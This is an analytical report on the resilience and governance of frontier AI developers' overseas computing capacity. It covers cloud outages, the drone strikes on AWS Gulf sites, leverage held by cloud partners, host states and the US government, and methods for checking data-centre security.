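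Customers in Bahrain had more time to leave, because only one zone failed in March. eWeek's *Iran Conflict Escalation Disrupts Amazon’s Middle East Cloud Operations* reports that drone activity disrupted the region again later that month. A second zone failed in April. By 6 May the database company MongoDB could no longer move or restore its customers' systems there, according to its *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). In September AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that most customers had already restarted in other regions.

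Amazon's engineers first adapted the S3 software to run on the equipment that still worked, so customers could save and retrieve new files before they could reliably read old ones. Amazon waived usage charges for March, at an estimated cost of $150 million, and later suspended billing in both regions. It is replacing the damaged UAE equipment and plans another update on Bahrain in early 2027. The status log describes repairs and workarounds, but no new design for a region that might lose two zones.

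### Did the US military use these sites?

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military, according to Haranas. The Iranian news agency Fars said the Guards had chosen the Bahrain site to identify the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work (TechRadar, *Iran state media claims strikes on AWS data centers were deliberate*).

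Fortune reports that the US military runs some work on AWS, including Claude for some intelligence functions. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that this is the unclassified version of Claude and that the military didn't disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. Neither article reports that this work ran in the damaged buildings. It could have run on AWS machines elsewhere, such as in Virginia.

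Two direct hits on separate UAE zones mean the attack was probably deliberate, whether or not the military used those buildings. The Guards' account is weaker evidence. In July they claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* reports that no official confirmed this and that Amazon's status page showed no new damage.

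A frontier developer can't fully control this risk, because its partner's other customers can help make a site a target. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) argues that running commercial and military work at the same site has become a liability. It also reports that the Guards published a target list with dozens of facilities run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies. Renting from a second American cloud in the Gulf would therefore give limited protection against another attack.

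### The software outage of October 2025

The October outage began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use to track their own operations. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its network addresses in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* explains how those addresses disappeared.

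One program regularly writes a new list of addresses, and three copies of a second program, each in a different zone, apply the latest list. Late on 19 October, Seattle time, one copy checked that its list was current but was then unusually slow to apply it. Meanwhile, another copy applied the newest list and started deleting outdated ones. The slow copy then overwrote the newest list with its old one. The clean-up deleted that old list, which left DynamoDB with no addresses. The software couldn't repair the empty record, and engineers needed more than two and a half hours to restore it by hand.

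Amazon ran three copies of the address system so that it would survive the loss of a zone, but two of the copies interfered with each other and caused the outage.

The outage continued after the addresses were restored. Another system manages Amazon's physical servers and has to check each one every few minutes, which it couldn't do without DynamoDB. When the database came back, so many servers were waiting to be checked that the checks timed out. Engineers had no established procedure for this and eventually restarted parts of the system. New machines then started without working network connections, which made some healthy equipment look faulty. Automatic failover therefore removed usable capacity until engineers switched it off. Launches of new machines took 14 hours to return to normal, although machines that were already running stayed healthy.

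The companies affected included Snapchat, Signal, the AI search company Perplexity and Britain's Lloyds Bank. Some problems also spread through Amazon's identity system, which checks what each user is allowed to do. For 93 minutes, customers in every region who used the main identity system couldn't query Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, because Redshift relied on a part of that system in Virginia. Some customers also couldn't sign in to the console in other regions.

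Amazon then switched off the faulty address software worldwide until it could fix the defect. Other regions were evidently running the same software and presumably had the same defect.

The two failures differ most in how long they lasted. Nearly all of the Virginia region was working again within a day, while the UAE and Bahrain regions were still down on 18 November 2026, more than eight months after the strikes, according to Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*. The average AWS incident in Sentivel's records lasted 1.8 hours. Software faults are usually short, but they can affect sites that a drone can't reach.

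### Why more countries don't solve the problem

Suppose a developer runs the same model in Ireland, India and Australia. A fire in Mumbai won't affect Dublin or Sydney. But the three sites may share several systems:

- **The control plane.** If it fails, the developer may be unable to start machines or redirect traffic, even where every building has power.
- **The identity system.** If it can't confirm who an engineer or program is, it may refuse access to working machines.
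- **Software updates.** A provider that installs a faulty update everywhere at once gives every site the same fault.

A shared Google Cloud system failed in June 2025. Google had installed new code in every region, and a policy change with blank fields made that code crash. Google's systems copied the change around the world within seconds, so regions on several continents failed together.

In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several supposedly independent sites. The cause can be software, but it can also be a war, as in the UAE and Bahrain, or the loss of a power grid or undersea cable that two sites share.

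Amazon tries to keep its regions independent, and in October most services outside Virginia kept working. But some dependencies between them have lasted for years. After an earlier Virginia outage, AWS (2021) described an internal network there that carried monitoring, address lookups, authorisation and part of the control plane.

A fault shared by all of Amazon's regions could stop most of the overseas inference that Anthropic runs through Amazon. It wouldn't directly stop the capacity Anthropic rents from Google or SpaceXAI. Anthropic could move requests there if the law allowed them to cross borders and those machines had room.

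### How much does a shared fault matter?

A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows why a small shared fault can matter more than adding another site. Assume that each of three sites is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year.

If the failures are independent, the chance that all three are down at a given moment is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. That is about 32 seconds a year.

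If a tenth of each site's downtime comes from a cause that stops all three together, that cause is active 0.1% of the time. Each site is down for its own reasons another 0.9% of the time, and the chance that all three are down for separate reasons at once is still less than one in a million. All three sites are therefore down together about 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year.

In general, if each of *n* sites is down a fraction *p* of the time and a share *b* of that downtime has a common cause, the chance that all are down is approximately:

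*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)ⁿ

Adding sites reduces only the second term, which is already tiny.

| Illustrative arrangement | Chance that all sites are down | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent sites | 1 in 1,000,000 | 32 seconds |
| Three sites, a tenth of downtime shared | About 1 in 1,000 | 8.8 hours |
| Four sites, a tenth of downtime shared | About 1 in 1,000 | 8.8 hours |
| The same three sites, plus one independent site at another provider | About 1 in 100,000 | 5 minutes |

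With these numbers, the shared cause would still double the risk if it accounted for only one ten-thousandth of each site's downtime.

A tenth may be too high for a large cloud provider. The October outage limited what customers could do outside Virginia, but it didn't shut down the other regions. In the model, a shared fault also stops everything, whereas a real one may block new machines and leave running ones alone. On the other hand, the five minutes in the last row is optimistic because it is based on the assumption that the two providers share nothing. If the developer's own software failed on every cloud at once for 0.01% of the time, that would add 53 minutes a year. A faulty new version of Claude could cause such a failure.

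### Spare capacity

A developer that wants to keep serving its customers after losing one site needs spare capacity at the others. If it needs 1 gigawatt and has three equal sites, each must have 500 megawatts so that any two can carry the full load. That brings the total to 1.5 gigawatts. The extra 500 megawatts would cost about $19 billion to build in Epoch AI's cost model, or about $8 billion a year at the price Anthropic agreed with Nscale in West Virginia.

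With five sites, the developer would need only 250 megawatts of spare capacity, but it would have to protect five copies of the weights instead of three.

The spare machines can run research or other work that the developer can interrupt, so the real loss is the value of the work delayed during an emergency. They need to be switched on with the model already loaded, because in both of Amazon's failures, customers who planned to start replacement machines found that they couldn't. AWS reported the same pattern in a smaller outage in Tokyo on 11 November 2026, when existing machines kept running but new ones failed to start or had connection problems for almost six hours.

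Relying on a cloud provider's general pool of spare machines is cheaper but riskier, because other customers will want them at the same time. Justin Copie, who runs an Amazon partner company, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce inference capacity is.

### A second provider

The October outage started a debate among engineers about spreading work over several regions or leaving the public cloud, according to InfoQ's *AWS DynamoDB outage postmortem* (2025). Using several regions of one provider is easier, but the work still depends on that provider's shared systems. Adding a second provider removes many of these dependencies and also helps if the first provider deliberately withdraws its service.

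Using a second cloud provider adds work as well as rent. Amazon, Google and Microsoft use different chips and management tools, so the developer has to adapt and test its model on each. It also has to secure another copy of the weights and negotiate another set of rules for the provider's staff. Anthropic already does much of this work, since all three clouds sell Claude. Its harder task is probably getting enough capacity from a second provider in each country where data has to stay.

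The developer must also check that the second provider is separate from the first. Microsoft rents machines from Nscale, for example, so a developer with contracts with both could end up using the same building in Norway twice.

A provider can reduce shared faults more cheaply by installing updates in one region first and waiting before continuing elsewhere. It can also limit what automatic systems may do in an emergency. After its October outage, for example, AWS promised to cap how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic between machines, can remove when health checks fail. Developers can also release their own software in stages.

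### Hardened buildings

Brookings lists reinforced construction, underground facilities, anti-drone jamming and air defences as ways to protect a data centre. It calls these measures costly but gives no figures, and warns that they may not stop a long campaign by cheap drones or protect power supplies outside the site. The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

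Most of a data centre's cost is in its computers, so a stronger building might be affordable. In Epoch AI's model, everything except servers and networks costs about $12 billion per gigawatt. As an illustration, hardening that added a fifth to that figure would cost $2.4 billion, or 6% of the total. This is well below the $19 billion for 500 megawatts of spare capacity, but it protects against far less. A hardened building still needs electricity and cooling, and it wouldn't have helped in the October 2025 outage. A developer that can choose its countries would spend less by avoiding a likely war zone than by hardening a site there. A backup in the Gulf would also need its own American export licence.

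### When the work can't cross a border

All these plans depend on whether the law lets the backup site do the work. The UAE usually has strict rules about keeping bank customers' data in the country, and Amazon had only one region there, so a bank that relied on Amazon needed permission to follow the company's advice to move to Europe. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (10 March 2026) reports that the central bank let banks temporarily move some data abroad after the strikes. Unlock Blockchain reports that the central bank decided case by case and didn't name preferred destinations, and that banks had asked for foreign backups before.

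Permission to copy a bank's records to another site may come too late if it is granted after a disaster, because the bank can't copy records from a data centre that has lost power. Inference is easier to move, since another site can hold the same model in advance and the customer sends only new questions. But if Claude needs the bank's stored files to answer them, those files must already be at the backup site.

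How much room a customer has depends on the rule:

| Where the data must stay | Possible backup on Amazon |
|---|---|
| Anywhere in the EU | Another EU region, such as Stockholm for Ireland |
| India | The other Indian region, if it has the model and enough machines |
| Britain | No second region, so another provider or an exemption |
| A contract names one region | Another region, if the customer agrees |

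A German company bound only by the GDPR may be able to use a site in Texas during an outage if it has already prepared the legal terms. A company under a strict rule to keep data in its own country can't do that. If that country has only one Amazon region, the company needs to arrange a second provider there, or get permission to keep a copy abroad, before an outage happens.

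## Who gains power when one partner runs the overseas capacity?

A developer can also lose capacity because its partner ends the contract or a government intervenes. How well it can resist either of them depends on where else it could run its models, so a partner that supplies little of its worldwide capacity can still be indispensable abroad. For example, a developer might have 10 gigawatts in total, including 1 gigawatt overseas that all comes from one partner. If that partner supplies nothing at home, it provides 10% of the developer's worldwide capacity but 100% of its overseas capacity.

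The partner's share of worldwide capacity better indicates whether the developer could survive a dispute. Without the foreign gigawatt, the developer's home sites would have to take on about 11% more work. The partner's share of overseas capacity matters more to customers whose data can't leave their region, because no home site can legally serve them. If their data must stay in one country, a second partner helps only if it has machines there.

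| How the 1 GW abroad is arranged | Largest partner's share worldwide | Overseas | In each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partner everywhere | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Two equal partners in different countries | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Two equal partners in every country | 5% | 50% | 50% |

### The partner's power over the developer

Anthropic can't easily leave Amazon. It owes at least $110 billion by April 2036 "regardless of actual usage" and must make up most shortfalls. It can end its agreements with Amazon, Google or Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, according to Zinner. If Amazon were slow to add machines in India, Anthropic could send new work elsewhere, but it couldn't credibly threaten to leave altogether.

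The minimum seems to tie Anthropic to Amazon as a company more than to Amazon's foreign sites. Zinner describes it as a single total, not divided by region. If the contract works that way, Anthropic could move its Asian inference to Google, wherever Google had room, and spend the same money on Amazon's machines in the United States.

Anthropic's own customers are much freer to leave. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that roughly 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that much of its revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut back or quit with little or no notice. If a partner delivered foreign capacity late, those customers could go to a competitor while Anthropic's minimum payments stayed the same. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic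 had $131 billion on hand in October. That is only about a sixth of the roughly $800 billion in computing commitments that Mowshowitz counted at the time.

Amazon also controls much of the contact with customers. An Indian bank that uses Claude through Bedrock has its contract with AWS and chooses Claude from a list that includes Amazon's own models. If Claude is short of capacity in Mumbai, the bank can switch to another model on Bedrock and remain an AWS customer.

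### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs, which could help them compete. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because even if Amazon's engineers never saw a customer's question or the model weights, Amazon would still know how many machines Claude uses in each region and how fast that number is growing.

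| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought under 2026 agreements | About $5.0 billion | About $10.0 billion |
| Older loans still outstanding | $6.2 billion | None described |
| Further financing available | Up to $15 billion | Up to $20 billion |
| Main condition | Computing-capacity milestones | Revenue targets and terms in other computing contracts |
| Limit on ownership | 12% | 14.99% |

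The figures in the table come from Zinner, who adds that each investor can waive its own limit. The shares give their owners little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by "strategic business partners".

Amazon's financing conditions probably matter more than votes. Its $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets capacity milestones under the two companies' commercial agreements. If those milestones depend on Amazon delivering machines, a delay by Amazon would hold up both the machines and the money. Amazon can also recover its older loans by paying Anthropic less under some of their commercial agreements, which presumably include sales of Claude through Bedrock.

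Owning a stake in the developer gives a supplier some reason to treat it well, but not enough to remove the conflict of interest. If Amazon owned its full 12% and charged Anthropic an extra dollar, it would gain the dollar and lose about 12 cents through its share of Anthropic's lower profit, leaving it about 88 cents better off. The risk of Anthropic failing is a stronger restraint, because Amazon would lose both a very large customer and a valuable investment.

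A January 2025 report by US Federal Trade Commission staff found that partnerships with AI developers had given cloud companies rights to be consulted and access to sensitive technical and business information. The deals also required developers to spend a large share of the cloud company's investment on that company's cloud. The report didn't find that any of this was illegal.

### Can SpaceX take its machines back?

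In May 2026, after renting the Colossus 1 cluster to Anthropic, Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The software developer Simon Willison, who reproduces the posts, called this a new kind of supply-chain risk because Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the clause wasn't in the press release and that it was unclear whether the contract contained it. No published contract text confirms the clause, so it is best treated as Musk's claim.

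SpaceX and Anthropic can each end their agreements on 90 days' notice, according to the passage from SpaceX's listing documents quoted by Willison (2026) and to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX also told investors that the structure lets it move the capacity to its "own internal initiatives if needed", as quoted in *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). SpaceX can therefore take the capacity back without showing that Claude has harmed anyone. A separate right to reclaim it for harm would add something only if SpaceX could use that right without waiting 90 days.

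According to Gizmodo, Musk described the original deal as a 180-day lease followed by 90 days' notice, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. Anthropic's prospectus, which also covers later deals, gives initial periods that end in January and March 2027, so the earliest exit under those terms would be in spring 2027. A new American data centre takes about two years to build, so 90 days' notice would give Anthropic about an eighth of that time to find a replacement.

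The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that SpaceX could use the exit clause to raise its price. If new state governors slowed the construction of data centres, he said, SpaceX could cancel and offer the same machines at two or three times the price, and Anthropic would have almost no choice. Musk replied that the clause works in both directions, because SpaceX would lose revenue if computing became plentiful and cheap. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reports both arguments, as well as similar exit clauses in SpaceX's deals with Google and the AI company Reflection AI.

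Palihapitiya is right about the direction but probably exaggerates the size. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives. Double that would be $6.2 billion, more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue of $5.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue is growing quickly, but SpaceX can't collect more than Anthropic can pay. SpaceX also makes more than half its money by renting computing to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*), so it would need another large customer before it could safely drop one.

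Colossus is in the United States, so its capacity isn't overseas. The same exit clause would be more dangerous in a contract for a developer's only site in a country with strict data rules, because the work couldn't move abroad.

### The developer's power over a small partner

With a small partner, the developer has most of the power at first. Anthropic's contract with Nscale for the West Virginia campus is worth $44.6 billion over six years, or $7.4 billion a year. Nscale's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $140.6 million, according to 金融界. At that rate, a year of the Anthropic contract is worth about 26 times Nscale's annual revenue. Over the same six months, Nscale spent $189.6 million directly on providing its services, more than it earned from them, and its net loss was $1.02 billion.

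Anthropic can also end the contract if Nscale misses certain milestones or fails to meet strict standards for continuous supply, according to 李. Nscale is a small company with no committed financing for the project, so it isn't in a strong position to resist those terms. It also had limited alternatives. The Next Web (2026) cites a Semafor report that Microsoft left the West Virginia project during a review of its data centre portfolio and that Google looked at the site and declined it.

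Microsoft's contracts with Nscale in Norway and Portugal are a better overseas example of this relation. Microsoft provided most of Nscale's revenue in 2025 and has its own cloud regions in Europe, so it depends less on Nscale than Nscale does on it. When Microsoft withdrew from Loughton, the site was left with no publicly announced customer, and Nscale can't impose a similar loss on Microsoft.

A partner that can't refuse a customer's demands may still fail that customer if it runs out of money. *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nscale owed that amount and told investors it would "require additional capital". If it ran out of money, its lenders could have more say over a site than the customer that dictated the contract. At Narvik, those lenders include four commercial banks and Norway's state export finance agency. Nvidia also has influence because it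 supplies Nscale's chips, owns shares in the company and backs about $860 million of its lease obligations.

Large customers can protect themselves through a separate agreement with the lenders that lets them keep using the machines, or bring in another operator, if the partner defaults. Developers and banks commonly use these terms for power stations and other large projects. Nscale's customers may already have them, but public accounts of the contracts don't cover this.

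### The host state's power over both

A host government's leverage is most obvious before a site opens, because it can delay permits. In the Carnegie model, a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre $178 million. If the cost rises in proportion to size, the same delay at the 1.44-gigawatt Queensland campus would cost about $2.6 billion. This is a rough estimate because the model site is in the United States, but it shows why a government that controls approvals can ask for a lot in return. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the same point and suggest that governments could offer faster reviews to projects that use clean energy or invest in the grid.

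The developer has leverage at this stage too, because it can go elsewhere. OpenAI left its planned projects in Norway and Britain before their machines were running, and neither government could make it stay.

Host governments gain bargaining power once a data centre is built. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern in mining and oil, where governments offered generous terms to attract investors and then demanded more once the money had been spent. Brookings makes a similar argument about data centres, warning that host states could use their leverage over American companies during a diplomatic dispute, and that moving the capacity quickly would be too expensive.

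A data centre differs from a mine in ways that help the investor. Most of its cost is in servers and networks, which the operator can move or stop replacing. After several years, the chips will be out of date and the host will want the operator to buy new ones. The model is even easier to move, because a developer can copy the weights to another site in less than an hour. But the developer can't move the grid connection or a customer that is legally bound to stay. To relocate, it would also need a site with spare power and, for some destinations, an American export licence.

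Brookings compares possible dependence on foreign AI data centres with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it calls the analogy imperfect and doesn't expect data centres to become as concentrated. The comparison is more convincing for training clusters, which Brookings has in mind, than for inference. A country that hosted most of a developer's training capacity could delay the developer's next model, while one that hosted only inference could mainly affect service to its own region.

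If Anthropic relies on a single partner, a host government has to pressure only one company. In India that company would be Amazon, which has data centres, employees and many other customers there. Amazon might accept a demand about Claude to protect the rest of its business. Anthropic would bear some of the consequences but might have no part in the negotiation. However, Amazon is also a large investor in India, so it can resist pressure better than a small local operator could.

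### The home state and the Pentagon's designation

The American government has power over both Anthropic and Amazon, as a regulator and a customer. In February 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether pressure on a developer would also affect its cloud partners.

Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on the military's use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label previously associated with companies tied to foreign adversaries. He also said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply the military. If the government had enforced that statement literally, they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and Anthropic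 could have lost its main computing capacity at home and abroad.

The formal designation in March was narrower. Anthropic said it covered only the use of Claude in work for the military, and the three cloud companies said they would keep offering Claude to their other customers. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic still included the Pentagon among the risks it described to investors in October, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

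The contracts from those months are better evidence of what the companies expected than their statements are. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March, Amazon signed its ten-year deal in April, and SpaceX, another large military contractor, signed a contract in May. They would hardly have committed so much if they had expected to cut Anthropic off.

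The pressure didn't spread beyond military work, but this was a weak test because the government never enforced the broad version of its threat, and no cloud company had to defy an order to keep serving Anthropic. A clearer law or a less sympathetic court could produce a different result. Anthropic's minimum payments wouldn't necessarily protect it either, because commercial contracts often excuse a supplier that can't legally perform.

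The June export-control order was more effective because it applied to Anthropic's models, whichever cloud they ran on. A customer in Frankfurt or Mumbai therefore faces more danger from direct control over the model than from pressure on the cloud partner.

A foreign partner would give some protection against the kind of threat Hegseth made. A company with no American military contracts would have had less to lose by staying with Anthropic. But it would probably still need American chips, and its own government could make demands.

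### What competition authorities are doing

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of cloud services in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British customers' spending and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. The CMA's inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose rules on how they treat customers.

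In March 2026 the CMA put off that step for cloud services after the two companies promised to make it cheaper to move data and easier to use several clouds. It announced that it would instead investigate Microsoft's business software, starting in May. Such investigations normally last up to nine months, so a decision would be due by February 2027.

The European Commission opened two investigations in November 2025 into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very powerful technology platforms. It aimed to finish them within 12 months. If it brings the services under the law, the companies will have six months to comply. A third investigation concerns whether the law's existing rules suit cloud services, and the Commission aimed to finish it within 18 months, by May 2027.

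Charges for moving data hardly affect a frontier developer, although they are a large part of this debate. At about 9 cents a gigabyte, a common list price at Amazon, moving a 2-terabyte model costs $180. Scarce machines, minimum payments and software written for particular chips tie the developer to its partner. Easier switching would help the developer indirectly, because a customer such as a bank could move to whichever cloud had the capacity to run Claude.

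The authorities have reviewed the investments separately. In 2024 the CMA decided that it couldn't investigate Amazon's partnership with Anthropic under its merger powers, partly because Anthropic's British sales were too small. It also found that Google hadn't gained enough influence over Anthropic for their partnership to count as a merger. Anthropic's British sales are probably large enough now. If only 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from Britain, that would be about £120 million, above the current turnover threshold of £100 million.

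Influence is harder to assess. Under its guidance, the CMA may examine any shareholding of 15% or more, but only occasionally examines a smaller one. Google's limit of 14.99% is just below that threshold, though the companies may have chosen it for other reasons. A test based on shares and votes is also poorly suited to Amazon's influence over Anthropic, which comes mostly from machines, loans and access to customers.

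### Three proposals for American policy

*Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, is the most favourable to building abroad. It recommends keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, and supplying less powerful computing to other partners so that they don't turn to China. It supports continued projects in the UAE and Saudi Arabia if security measures prevent those countries from overtaking the United States in computing. For Brazil and India, it recommends individual agreements between governments.

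Phillips-Robins and colleagues would favour democracies, arguing that no single one can build enough by itself and that a coalition could pool energy, capital and supply chains. Its members would approve one another's investments faster and share standards for reporting incidents. The coalition would also reduce the power of any one host, because a developer could move its next project to another member. This works only if other members can build quickly, and by the paper's estimates Britain and Germany are much slower than the United States.

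Brookings is more cautious but doesn't oppose foreign sites. It wants governments to decide which work can go to which countries, and under what conditions, before the investments become too costly to reverse. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, funds the project. Google has a commercial interest in the answer, although Brookings says its publications represent only their authors' views.

The main disagreement is about the Gulf. CNAS published its report in July 2025, before Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites, and its safeguards for the Gulf mostly aim to keep technology secure and preserve the American lead. Brookings gives more weight to the physical danger, which no agreement with the host can remove. The Brookings position is stronger for frontier training, where losing a site could delay a model by months. The CNAS approach is reasonable for inference that serves Gulf customers, if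 the developer can accept losing the site.

All three proposals focus on countries, so they only partly address dependence on a company. A developer could spread its capacity across Australia, Britain, Japan and Norway, as a coalition of democracies would encourage, and still rent all of it from Amazon. Brookings comes closest to addressing this when it says the risks depend partly on whether a large American cloud provider or a foreign company operates the site.

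### Would fewer operators be safer?

The best argument for a single partner is that it makes theft of the model weights less likely. Every operator that holds the weights is another organisation that spies can infiltrate. Strong security also has large fixed costs, such as guards, specialist engineers and custom hardware. Amazon can spread these over many sites, while a small provider that is losing money may be tempted to spend too little on them. A developer can also inspect one partner more thoroughly than five.

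To illustrate the trade-off, assume that each year, each partner has a 2% chance of losing the weights and a separate 2% chance of withdrawing its service. Assume also that problems at one partner don't change the chance of problems at another.

| Partners | Chance that at least one loses the weights | Chance that all withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 2% |
| Two | 4% | 0.04% |
| Three | 5.9% | 0.0008% |

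Adding a second partner makes a complete withdrawal of overseas capacity 50 times less likely but almost doubles the chance that the model's weights are stolen. Using two partners could therefore be worse for a dangerous model, because customers can recover from a few weeks without Claude but nobody can take back stolen weights.

Most of the benefit of adding partners comes from the second one, so a developer doesn't need a long list. It can also choose a company that already holds its model weights. Google already sells Claude, for instance, so using Google as a backup in India would add a site to protect but no new organisation. If the only available second partner has weak security, the developer could give it an older model, which would let customers keep working and do less harm if stolen.

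Regulators have a similar reason to prefer a few large operators, because they couldn't examine hundreds of small ones as closely. In November 2025, European financial supervisors named 19 technology companies as critical to the financial system, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and placed them under direct oversight. However, a regulator has little power over a company if suspending it would do too much damage. If Amazon ran the only machines in a country that could serve Claude to banks, ordering it to stop after a security failure would also cut the banks off from Claude. The regulator could realistically threaten to give that order if a second provider were already serving the country.

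## How can outsiders check that the security standards are kept?

A regulator can't credibly threaten to suspend a data centre over poor security unless it can find out how good the security is. For now, outsiders depend mostly on what developers and cloud partners choose to tell them. There are six main ways to check independently, but several were designed to detect chip smuggling and reveal little about whether a thief could copy model weights.

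| Method | Who observes what | How a company could evade it | Does it work across borders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | A hired firm tests documents, logs and a sample of controls | Leave the weakest site out of the audit | Yes, if the contract allows visits |
| Inspection under a licence | US officials see chips, buildings and records | Prepare for the visit and relax afterwards | Only where the chips need a licence and the host government agrees |
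| Incident report | The company tells a regulator what it has noticed | Keep poor logs, or call the incident minor | Partly, because each country has its own rules |
| Customer identity check | The cloud partner checks a customer's name and owners | Rent through a shell company or reseller | Partly, because ownership records vary |
| Chip location check | A server times a chip's replies | Leave the chip in place and rent it to a banned customer | Yes |
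| Attestation | An outsider checks a signed record of a machine's software | Forge the record with a hardware attack | Yes |

### Audits and inspections

An auditor reads policies, interviews staff and tests a sample of records. Audits are therefore much better at finding frequent violations than a single theft. Suppose two people must approve every access to the model weights, but administrators ignore the rule 5% of the time. A random sample of 50 accesses has a 92% chance of including at least one violation. If the only violation is a single theft among 10,000 accesses, the same sample has a 0.5% chance of including it.

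The auditor also needs a standard to test against, and the usual cloud certificates don't cover the theft of model weights by a state. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* adds that current standards rarely require enough protection against electromagnetic leaks, except at classified sites, and that ordinary monitoring tools may not handle the volume of data in an AI cluster. The foundation recommends adding AI requirements to an established standard until a dedicated one exists.

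The US standards agency, NIST, has drafted an *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which was open for public comment until 25 September. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft analyses threats and gaps and proposes basic security measures. Auditors can use it as a checklist, but it isn't yet a standard that a site can pass or fail.

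Government inspectors have more power than a hired auditor because they can hold up a company's next shipment of chips. But they can do this only where the chips need an export licence, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't have this power over the Amazon machines that run Claude in India. It does in the UAE, though the inspection terms there aren't public.

Nvidia also visits customers after delivery to check that its chips are where they should be. These visits can catch smuggling, but Nvidia is checking on its own customers, and inspectors who find every chip in place still learn little about who can read the weights stored on them. An operator could also prepare for an announced visit. Inspectors can make that harder by arriving at short notice and choosing on the day which serial numbers to check.

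### Incident reports

Incident reports depend on the company noticing a breach and deciding it is serious. According to IAPS, OpenAI didn't notify the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged the attacker was acting alone, without links to a foreign government. That judgement may have been right, but an intelligence agency would have been better placed to make it.

A rented site is easier to check in one respect, because two companies may have to report the same theft. In the EU, the cloud partner has reporting duties under the NIS2 security law, and a developer that has signed the AI code of practice has reporting duties under that code. If only one of them reports, a regulator can ask the other why it didn't. The two companies may report to different authorities, so this works only if those authorities compare reports.

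### Who is renting the machines?

In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify who was using their servers to train AI models, much as banks verify their customers. Shah and Feldman describe the proposal as effectively dead. The November 2026 remote-access rule brought back part of the idea by including checks on who owns a data centre's customers.

A customer could evade these checks by renting through a reseller or a company whose real owner is hidden. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. American export law generally treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a company that checked carefully and was deceived would have a good defence. The details could still change, because BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

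The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wants host governments to help. In the text of its rule, it said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reported that Singapore was assessing the effects and that the crackdown could end Southeast Asia's data centre boom. Singapore therefore has a strong reason to cooperate, but it also has a reason not to search thoroughly for violations, because it could lose business if it found them.

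Identity checks on customers protect frontier developers only indirectly. Anthropic could learn who else rents machines in the same region if its partner agreed to share the results, but the checks don't test how well the partner protects Claude's weights.

### Estimating a chip's location from network delay

Satellite positioning is a poor way to track AI chips because the signals often can't get through data centre walls and an operator can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. IAPS's 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends timing the chip's replies to messages instead.

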